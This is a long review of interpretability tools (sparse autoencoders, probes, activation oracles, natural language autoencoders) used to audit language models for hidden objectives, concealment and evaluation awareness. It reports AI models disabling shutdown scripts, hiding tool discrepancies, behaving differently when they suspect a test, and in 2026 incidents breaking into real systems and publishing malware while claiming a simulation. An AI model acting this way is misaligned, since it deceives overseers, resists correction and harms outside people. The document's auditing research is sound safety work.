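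Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, stable features almost disappeared, but automated descriptions could still score highly. The seed check can therefore reveal a failure that the description scores don't.

The main consequence for an auditor is that failing to find a feature with one SAE is only weak evidence that the network lacks it. If a fresh SAE finds a given feature with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independently trained SAEs all miss it is $(1-p)^k$. Five SAEs all miss the feature 17% of the time if $p = 0.3$ and 77% of the time if $p = 0.05$. In the second case, searching for the feature by training more SAEs takes a lot of compute.

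### Give a probe a meaningless task

A probe may be accurate because the activations encode a property, or because the probe is powerful enough to memorise the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control task to tell these apart. The researcher gives every distinct word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

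Suppose two probes use the same layer to classify words as nouns or verbs, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 62% | 33 points |
| Large network | 97% | 94% | 3 points |

The large probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising the vocabulary. The linear probe memorises poorly, so its 95% accuracy is better evidence that the activations separate nouns from verbs. Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern in real part-of-speech probes, where linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

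When a probe's selectivity is low, its accuracy can't establish that the activations contain the property, though the property may still be there. Testing whether the model uses the property requires an intervention, even when selectivity is high.

The choice of control task can also mislead. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, which makes the task unlike language and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had found it the most selective. The paper attributes this to the check's false premise that activations contain nothing that helps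 with random labels. Activations usually encode which word the model is reading, and the random labels depend on that word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which takes account of both the final accuracy and the effort of extracting the labels.

A good control task tests for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserved the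 link between position and success. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, so position alone cannot explain their scores. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, their average lead was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Compare with the cheapest method

A tool can pass these checks and still be less useful than something simpler. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help to build better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, that used the raw activations.

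For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They then compared the two choices on separate test data, to keep lucky results from deciding the comparison. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

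One feature shows how a reasonable description can mislead. It responded to mentions of living rooms and identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the same scale. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score dropped to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Someone relying on the description alone would have expected it to work in both languages.

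The strength of the baseline matters too. When SAE probes and baselines both used only the last token of each text, SAE probes did better on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines could as well. Much of the apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probes more of the text than the baselines.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in kinds of user requests not seen in training. Linear probes did better and needed little compute, and the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

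These results show that SAEs are a poor default for classification when labelled examples exist, but not how SAEs compare when nobody knows what to label. Kantamneni and colleagues found one such case in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and on inspection the feature was often right. Using a majority vote of three language models, they estimated that 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression later revealed the same errors, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. They also warn that even a perfect list of a model's features might improve probes only slightly, so probing is an imperfect test of whether an SAE has found the right ones.

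### Look for rival explanations

The last check applies to a complete account of how a network produces its output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit.

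When run with the rest of the network removed, 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates consistent with their activations in 535.8 ways on average, or 45,543 in total. A search in the opposite direction started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if swapping their activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 perfect matches. Because these included some for each algorithm, even a perfect score on a causal test could not determine which algorithm the network used.

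When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had exactly one circuit explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

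These are toy networks, and the numbers do not apply to language models, where nobody can list all the circuits. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. They also doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve it, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

An auditor needs to choose between rival explanations only if they lead to different decisions, and can accept any answer that all of them give. If they predict different results from an edit to the network, the auditor should make the edit and see which prediction is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test them against.

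### Using a tool that fails some of the checks

Many researchers who accept these results continue to use the tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. It now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on tasks with a clear outcome. It no longer expects to reverse-engineer a whole network soon, but it still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Examples include a model's internal record of whether it knows facts about a person or place, and a hidden goal other researchers had trained into a model. When the team has a specific question, it prefers to build a dataset for it and use simpler methods.

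Sometimes the simplest method is enough. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that it would be shut down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team had found an explanation and successfully tested it without examining the model's activations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also cites work at Anthropic in which a simple steering vector was more effective than complex methods at suppressing a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested.

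This is a good defence of using an imperfect tool to generate hypotheses. A false lead from an SAE wastes some time, but a separate experiment will usually expose it. The defence is much weaker when an auditor finds no suspicious feature and concludes that the model is safe, because no later experiment will reveal a feature that the SAE missed. The results on seeds and rare features suggest that such misses are common.

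The team acknowledges that judging tools by practical tasks has its own risks. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could do very well on a benchmark and fail against real deception. A commenter on the post argues that choosing research by its foreseeable benefits discourages the open-ended curiosity behind major scientific discoveries. The team agrees that some researchers should pursue more basic work, but believes that too many already prefer it. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels likewise support further work on more ambitious SAEs by people who have a promising idea, as long as those people don't take this as a reason to trust current SAEs.

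## Auditing a model for hidden or unexplained behaviour

Since interpretability tools produce hypotheses that still need testing, auditors use them in the middle of an audit and rely on other evidence at the end. The usual order is:

1. Fix the question and the access. Asking whether a model has a hidden goal calls for a wider search than asking why it answered one message in Russian. The auditor also needs to know what is available: only the model's replies, or also its activations, training data and earlier checkpoints.
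2. Collect transcripts, which are records of the model's conversations and actions. They should include similar cases in which the behaviour did not occur.
3. Read the activations at chosen points in those transcripts, and write down the hypotheses they suggest.
4. Test each hypothesis with a method that does not share the first tool's weaknesses, such as rewording the prompt or changing an activation.
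5. Trace the behaviour to its cause, which is often a group of training examples.
6. Report the result with a level of confidence, and list the tests that could have refuted it.

Collecting the transcripts can be a large job. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The first search, which relied on AI agents, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed them. This wider scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

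### A blind search for a planted objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this kind of investigation in a blind game. Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judges by scoring responses. One group of researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as fact, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five as well. This was good evidence that it had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, because the 52 behaviours had nothing else in common. The researchers also trained the model never to admit its reasons.

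Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three of them had a representative sample of its training data. After some open exploration, the organisers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data answered correctly, and the team without it failed.

Several of the teams' tactics needed no access to activations. They listed the oddities the model showed in conversation and asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They also wrote the opening words of a private planning note for the model to finish, and it sometimes wrote that it should not mention reward models. Marks and colleagues found another weakness when they made the model write both sides of a conversation.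 It had learned to keep its secret only in the role of assistant, and in the role of user it sometimes asked directly about the secret.

The best-performing team used an SAE. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features that became active, and in 90 minutes found the training documents about reward models. The researchers then used the same sentence to search the training data for texts with a similar meaning and found the documents equally well, so the SAE may not have exposed knowledge that the model was hiding.

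The SAE was more useful when the auditor started from an odd behaviour instead of a suspicion. In one example, the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar texts returns only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they were a cause of the model adding chocolate.

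Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since there were only four teams and only one lacked the data. The game was also easier than many real audits in one respect, because a small set of documents explained everything. When no such documents exist, or the auditor can't see them, the explanation has to come from the model itself. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are meant to extract it by turning activations into text.

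### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic usually starts with a copy of the target model. The oracle's prompt contains a question, the number of the layer that the activations came from, and one placeholder token for each activation. If $a_i$ is the $i$-th activation and $r_i$ is the oracle's own vector at the $i$-th placeholder after its first layer, the researchers replace $r_i$ with

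$$r_i + a_i$$

and let the oracle write its answer as usual.

Training requires questions with known answers, which come from three sources. In some examples, the target model has instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle learns to answer questions about that behaviour from the activations alone. Other examples are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification tasks, such as whether a text is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the text just before or after the token that the activation came from. These examples need no labels, so the researchers can produce them in large numbers.

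To use the oracle, an auditor picks some activations and types a question. One test uses a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which it gives hints for a secret word without ever stating it. The auditor takes the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's reply and asks, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks of this kind. On the fourth, clever prompting was enough to make the model reveal its secret. The oracles' training used only activations from the original models, before the fine-tuning that added the secrets.

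A correct answer may reflect the oracle's own reasoning. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine those facts and answer "Irish", and the auditor would wrongly attribute that conclusion to the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related objection called text inversion. A model trained to predict the words near an activation may reconstruct the text that the target is reading and answer from that. In Taboo, the text never includes the secret word, but it does include hints from which a good player can guess it. A fair control would give only the hints to an ordinary language model and count how often it guesses correctly.

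### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions an auditor thinks to ask, and the wording of those questions matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that simple rewordings changed the scores of its own oracles by about 10%. The paper's alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation without needing a question.

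An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's vector with a scaled copy of the activation $h$, and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only this text. It keeps just the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, and a final learned transformation converts its last vector into an estimate of $h$. Training minimises the average squared error of the round trip:

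$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. An SAE does the same thing with a list of feature strengths in the middle instead of text. To make the error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it to the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

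Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average produced an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and summarises what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually raises the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

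The second stage uses reinforcement learning because ordinary gradients can't pass from the error through the sampled words to the verbaliser's weights. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. The reward is the negative squared error, so training makes descriptions with lower error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbaliser helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

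This method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, which has 27 billion weights, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

Auditors also have to choose which layer to examine. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to the model from the blind game, descriptions from a verbaliser trained at a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model errors and sometimes named the invented study that described them. A verbaliser trained two-thirds of the way through the network produced descriptions of individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but not of what connected them. Automated auditors using the earlier-layer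 NLA sometimes identified the objective without seeing the training data, which no team had managed in the original game.

### False statements in the explanations

The main objection to NLAs is that their explanations include fabricated details. In explaining the first line of a couplet about a man and a carrot, the verbaliser quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this problem by having a language model extract the checkable claims from explanations of ordinary text and compare them with the text. They found that a substantial share of the claims were false.

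The explanations were right about a text's general theme more often than about names, and they were least reliable on quotations and other fine details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, they correctly described the subject but also named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur when the researchers read the last ten tokens of a text one by one. The auditors therefore give weight to themes and to claims that recur across several tokens, and they treat a striking detail that appears once as probably invented.

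The training objective does little to prevent such errors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the round trip tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "French" for activations that encode Italian, and "Italian" for those that encode French. The reconstructor would learn to swap them back, so reconstruction would be perfect even though every explanation was wrong.

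The warm start makes such a wholesale swap unlikely, because the words begin with their usual meanings, but a small error can survive more easily. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify the false claims in a particular transcript. They also shuffled the explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. That is good evidence against a secret code in the choice of words, but not against false claims, which paraphrase and translation preserve.

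Longer training may not reduce false claims in activation explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased under the standard recipe. Its remedy, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing the range of activations it could refer to, rather than for identifying a single one. On three families of open models, this slowed the growth of unsupported details, and the explanations remained just as useful for predicting behaviour.

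*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) recommends judging each claim separately, since one explanation can contain both true and false claims. Auditors can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't look up whether a model was planning to deceive someone. The advice about themes and repetition is based entirely on claims that can be checked. Repetition has another weakness, because neighbouring tokens often have similar activations, so a verbaliser that misreads one may misread the next in the same way.

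Editing an explanation offers a partial test of claims about the model's processing. The auditor changes a few words in $z$ to make $z'$, passes both through the reconstructor, and uses the difference as a steering vector:

$$v = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

In the carrot couplet, the explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had already chosen "rabbit" as its rhyme by the end of the first line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation and added the resulting vector at the line break. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

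Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers earned a penalty. The edit did not tell the model to pick an odd number, but the resulting vector increased odd answers more than a random vector did. This suggests that the explanations captured information the model used to choose its answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

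### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If an auditor has both a fine-tuned model and the original, subtraction can isolate what changed. Both models process the same text $x$, and the auditor computes

$$d(x) = h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x)$$

Taking the difference between the activations cancels much of what they share, such as the topic of the text. The remainder should mostly reflect the fine-tuning, and an oracle or verbaliser can describe it. Anthropic tried this on models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Oracles could often identify the subject of those examples from the difference alone.

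*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the same kind of subtraction in Taboo models. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Further reinforcement learning on activation differences improved the results, including on models not used in that training.

Auditors can also use an existing verbaliser on the fine-tuned model without subtracting anything, so they don't have to train a new one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on twelve Taboo models built from four base models. The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. If positions were independent, an auditor who read the explanations at ten positions would miss the word 22% of the time at the lower rate and 4% at the higher one.

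The comparison shows only what one stage of training changed, so it can miss a fault that was already in the original model.

### Faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to the activations from five such transcripts, each with a different language, and counted the references to languages in the explanations. References to the language the model eventually used appeared well before the model started writing in it, while references to other non-English languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to treat the user's first language as something other than English.

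The mention of vodka in one of the messages didn't seem to explain why the model answered in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Since the messages contained so little evidence of a foreign speaker, the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, a model trained on the pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a foreign speaker. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

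This is a strong case because the hypothesis predicted something specific that could easily have been absent. It is also hard to think of a question an auditor could have asked an activation oracle that would have led to the same idea. Measuring how much of the behaviour the data caused would require retraining the model without those examples.

A second fault was that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored its tools' results. The auditors gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had secretly rigged to return 492. They also told the model that the user could not see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

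The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The auditors took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch as it wrote but had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked the account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly SAE features influence a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the problem, and another for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the model drew more strongly on its own earlier result. The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but it doesn't settle the interpretation of the references to deception, which rests on the NLA and on where those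 references appeared in the transcript.

NLAs also helped diagnose a fault in which the model repeatedly calculated 24 but wrote 48 as the answer. The auditors already suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and the NLAs' explanations helped them trace the behaviour to its training data.

### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, possibly without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns that the engineer who is going to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion in its reasoning. An NLA explanation from the same transcript, however, described "a constructed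 scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this is by generating explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A language model then judged whether each explanation referred to an evaluation, and they flagged the transcript if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 97% of them.

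The researchers applied this measure to sixteen evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the measure flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In ordinary conversations with users, it flagged less than 1%. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

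Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers made three kinds of change that should make this belief more or less likely, and checked whether the measure moved in the predicted direction.

| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real use instead of evaluations | Lower | Low on real use, above 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Higher or lower | As predicted on all six evaluations they newly sampled |
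| Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations |

For the last of these, a formal chemistry question with four lettered options became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Several of the differences were small enough to be noise, and on some evaluations the measure started too low to fall much.

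The results are consistent with awareness, but the verbaliser might be describing the style of the text rather than the model's belief about it, since real conversations and realistic prompts contain fewer of the features that mark a benchmark. The judge was supposed to exclude mere descriptions of format, yet it counted an explanation that the text was "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model could also recognise the format without changing its behaviour.

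Steering avoids that problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged, but it introduces another. The researchers made the steering vector from the difference between a prompt that announces a test and one that doesn't. If the vector is still present in the activations the verbaliser reads, the verbaliser's output may just reflect the vector. The evidence is more convincing where steering also changes what the model says. In three alignment evaluations from the original audit, steering away from awareness reduced both the NLA measure and the suspicions the model expressed openly.

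The percentages themselves mean little, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, because one positive out of 50 is an arbitrary threshold. If each explanation has a probability $q$ of being positive and they are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

This is 5% when $q$ is 0.1% and 39% when $q$ is 1%. The 26% on SWE-bench would require only about 0.6% of explanations to be positive. A slight change in the judge's standards could therefore change the headline figure a lot, though it would matter less for comparisons between evaluations that use the same judge.

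The measure can also underestimate how often the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected one, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands. Even the explanations of tokens right next to an openly stated suspicion often showed no sign of it. The model could therefore still recognise an evaluation that has a low score.

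Stopping the model and asking it whether the transcript comes from an evaluation takes far fewer resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring an NLA. The question may prompt the model to combine clues that it had not combined while working, and a deceptive model could lie. A verbaliser sees one activation at a time and is rewarded for describing it fully, so it has less information to combine and less incentive to mislead. Both arguments are reasonable, but the researchers present the first as speculation, and neither rules out false statements by the verbaliser.

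### Investigations of real incidents in 2026

After the four security incidents, Anthropic had a reason to use these tools to investigate harm that had already happened. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

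In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the incidents as a simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic largely accepted that description and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model said.

The investigators compared the written reasoning with the activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, an NLA explanation described something as real, although nothing in the nearby text did. They also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Uncertain words such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

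Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts. In one example, the explanation referred to a "real Stripe Checkout page", which could describe the page's appearance rather than the world outside the test. The lens only scores single words, so it is less likely to produce a made-up story, but the difference it showed is small.

The investigators also interrupted the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions could affect real people. Of the 2,430 answers in which the model denied this, 103 showed signs of rationalisation, such as an explanation that the model was "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if at least ten tokens showed such signs in at least three of five repeated readings. This threshold guards against random errors by the verbaliser, but it does not rule out a more innocent interpretation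 that the investigators raise themselves. The model was writing an argument that would allow it to continue, so the explanation may only describe the visible text.

In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into several outside systems before recognising one as a real company and stopping. Here the investigators looked for a control. They found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but then carried on with its task, and in none of the answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is the right comparison, but signals this rare need a large control group, because at the same rate a control group of twenty answers would be expected to contain only about one.

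Experiments on the models' behaviour gave clearer results. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original transcript, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of actions. The investigators then reran the model from the moment before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by that route. These experiments, which don't require interpreting any activations, show that the model's stated belief in a simulation did not control its actions in the way its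 reasoning implied.

The search for a cause was less successful than it was for the Russian replies. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared during the model's reinforcement learning but did not become more common as it continued, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Adding training tasks designed to improve alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic has asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate the incidents.

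The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar case in August. Mythos 5 again had internet access during a cybersecurity test, and in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the institute's own investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the test as a simulation, studied what the model did and wrote, and questioned it about the limits of its task (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This agrees with the behavioural findings from the PyPI incident, and other companies' models gave similar results.

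Investigators may not always be able to learn this much from behaviour and written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites both of Anthropic's investigations as examples of why the company's interpretability team now prioritises explaining misbehaviour after the fact. The team changed its priorities partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

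## Measuring whether access to internals helps an auditor

Anthropic's investigators read activations alongside transcripts, training data and behavioural experiments, so their reports can't show how much they would have missed without the activations. Measuring that requires a controlled comparison, in which researchers give one auditor a tool, withhold it from an otherwise identical auditor, and have both examine models whose behaviour the researchers already know. The difference between the auditors' success rates is the tool's uplift.

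Measuring this with human auditors is hard because a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Researchers therefore use an investigator agent, a language model that questions the target model, calls whatever tools it has and reports what it found. They can run the agent hundreds of times, and it remembers nothing from one run to the next. Internal access clearly helped in one of four such tests from 2026, helped only with certain tools or models in two, and made no difference in the fourth.

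### Fourteen planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in the right context. They planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way.

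The new models often admitted their behaviour when asked. In an earlier post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 51% of test prompts for the models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations. They therefore trained the models to conceal their behaviour. The weaker version of this training taught a model to imitate replies from which a second model had removed the confession. The stronger version also penalised the original confessions and cut the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. There were 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and combined with two kinds of concealment training, which gave 56 models.

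The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the target and set the target's standing instructions, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten candidate behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct. The investigator did 16 runs on each model with each tool. Without an extra tool, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

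The five white-box tools were an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two steering vectors. Their average effect depended on how the researchers trained the target.

| Behaviour planted with | Concealment training | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
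| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each row compares the tools with only 224 runs of the default agent. The default agent's success rate therefore has a standard error of up to about 3 points, and the losses on the harder models could be due to chance. Results also varied widely between tools, which the averages don't show. A steering vector meant to make the target more honest reduced success to 22.3% overall. The published figures imply that the other four tools averaged about 3 points above the default agent across all 56 models. The best of these four were the activation oracle and the second steering vector, which was derived from replies that the researchers had started with the opening of a confession.

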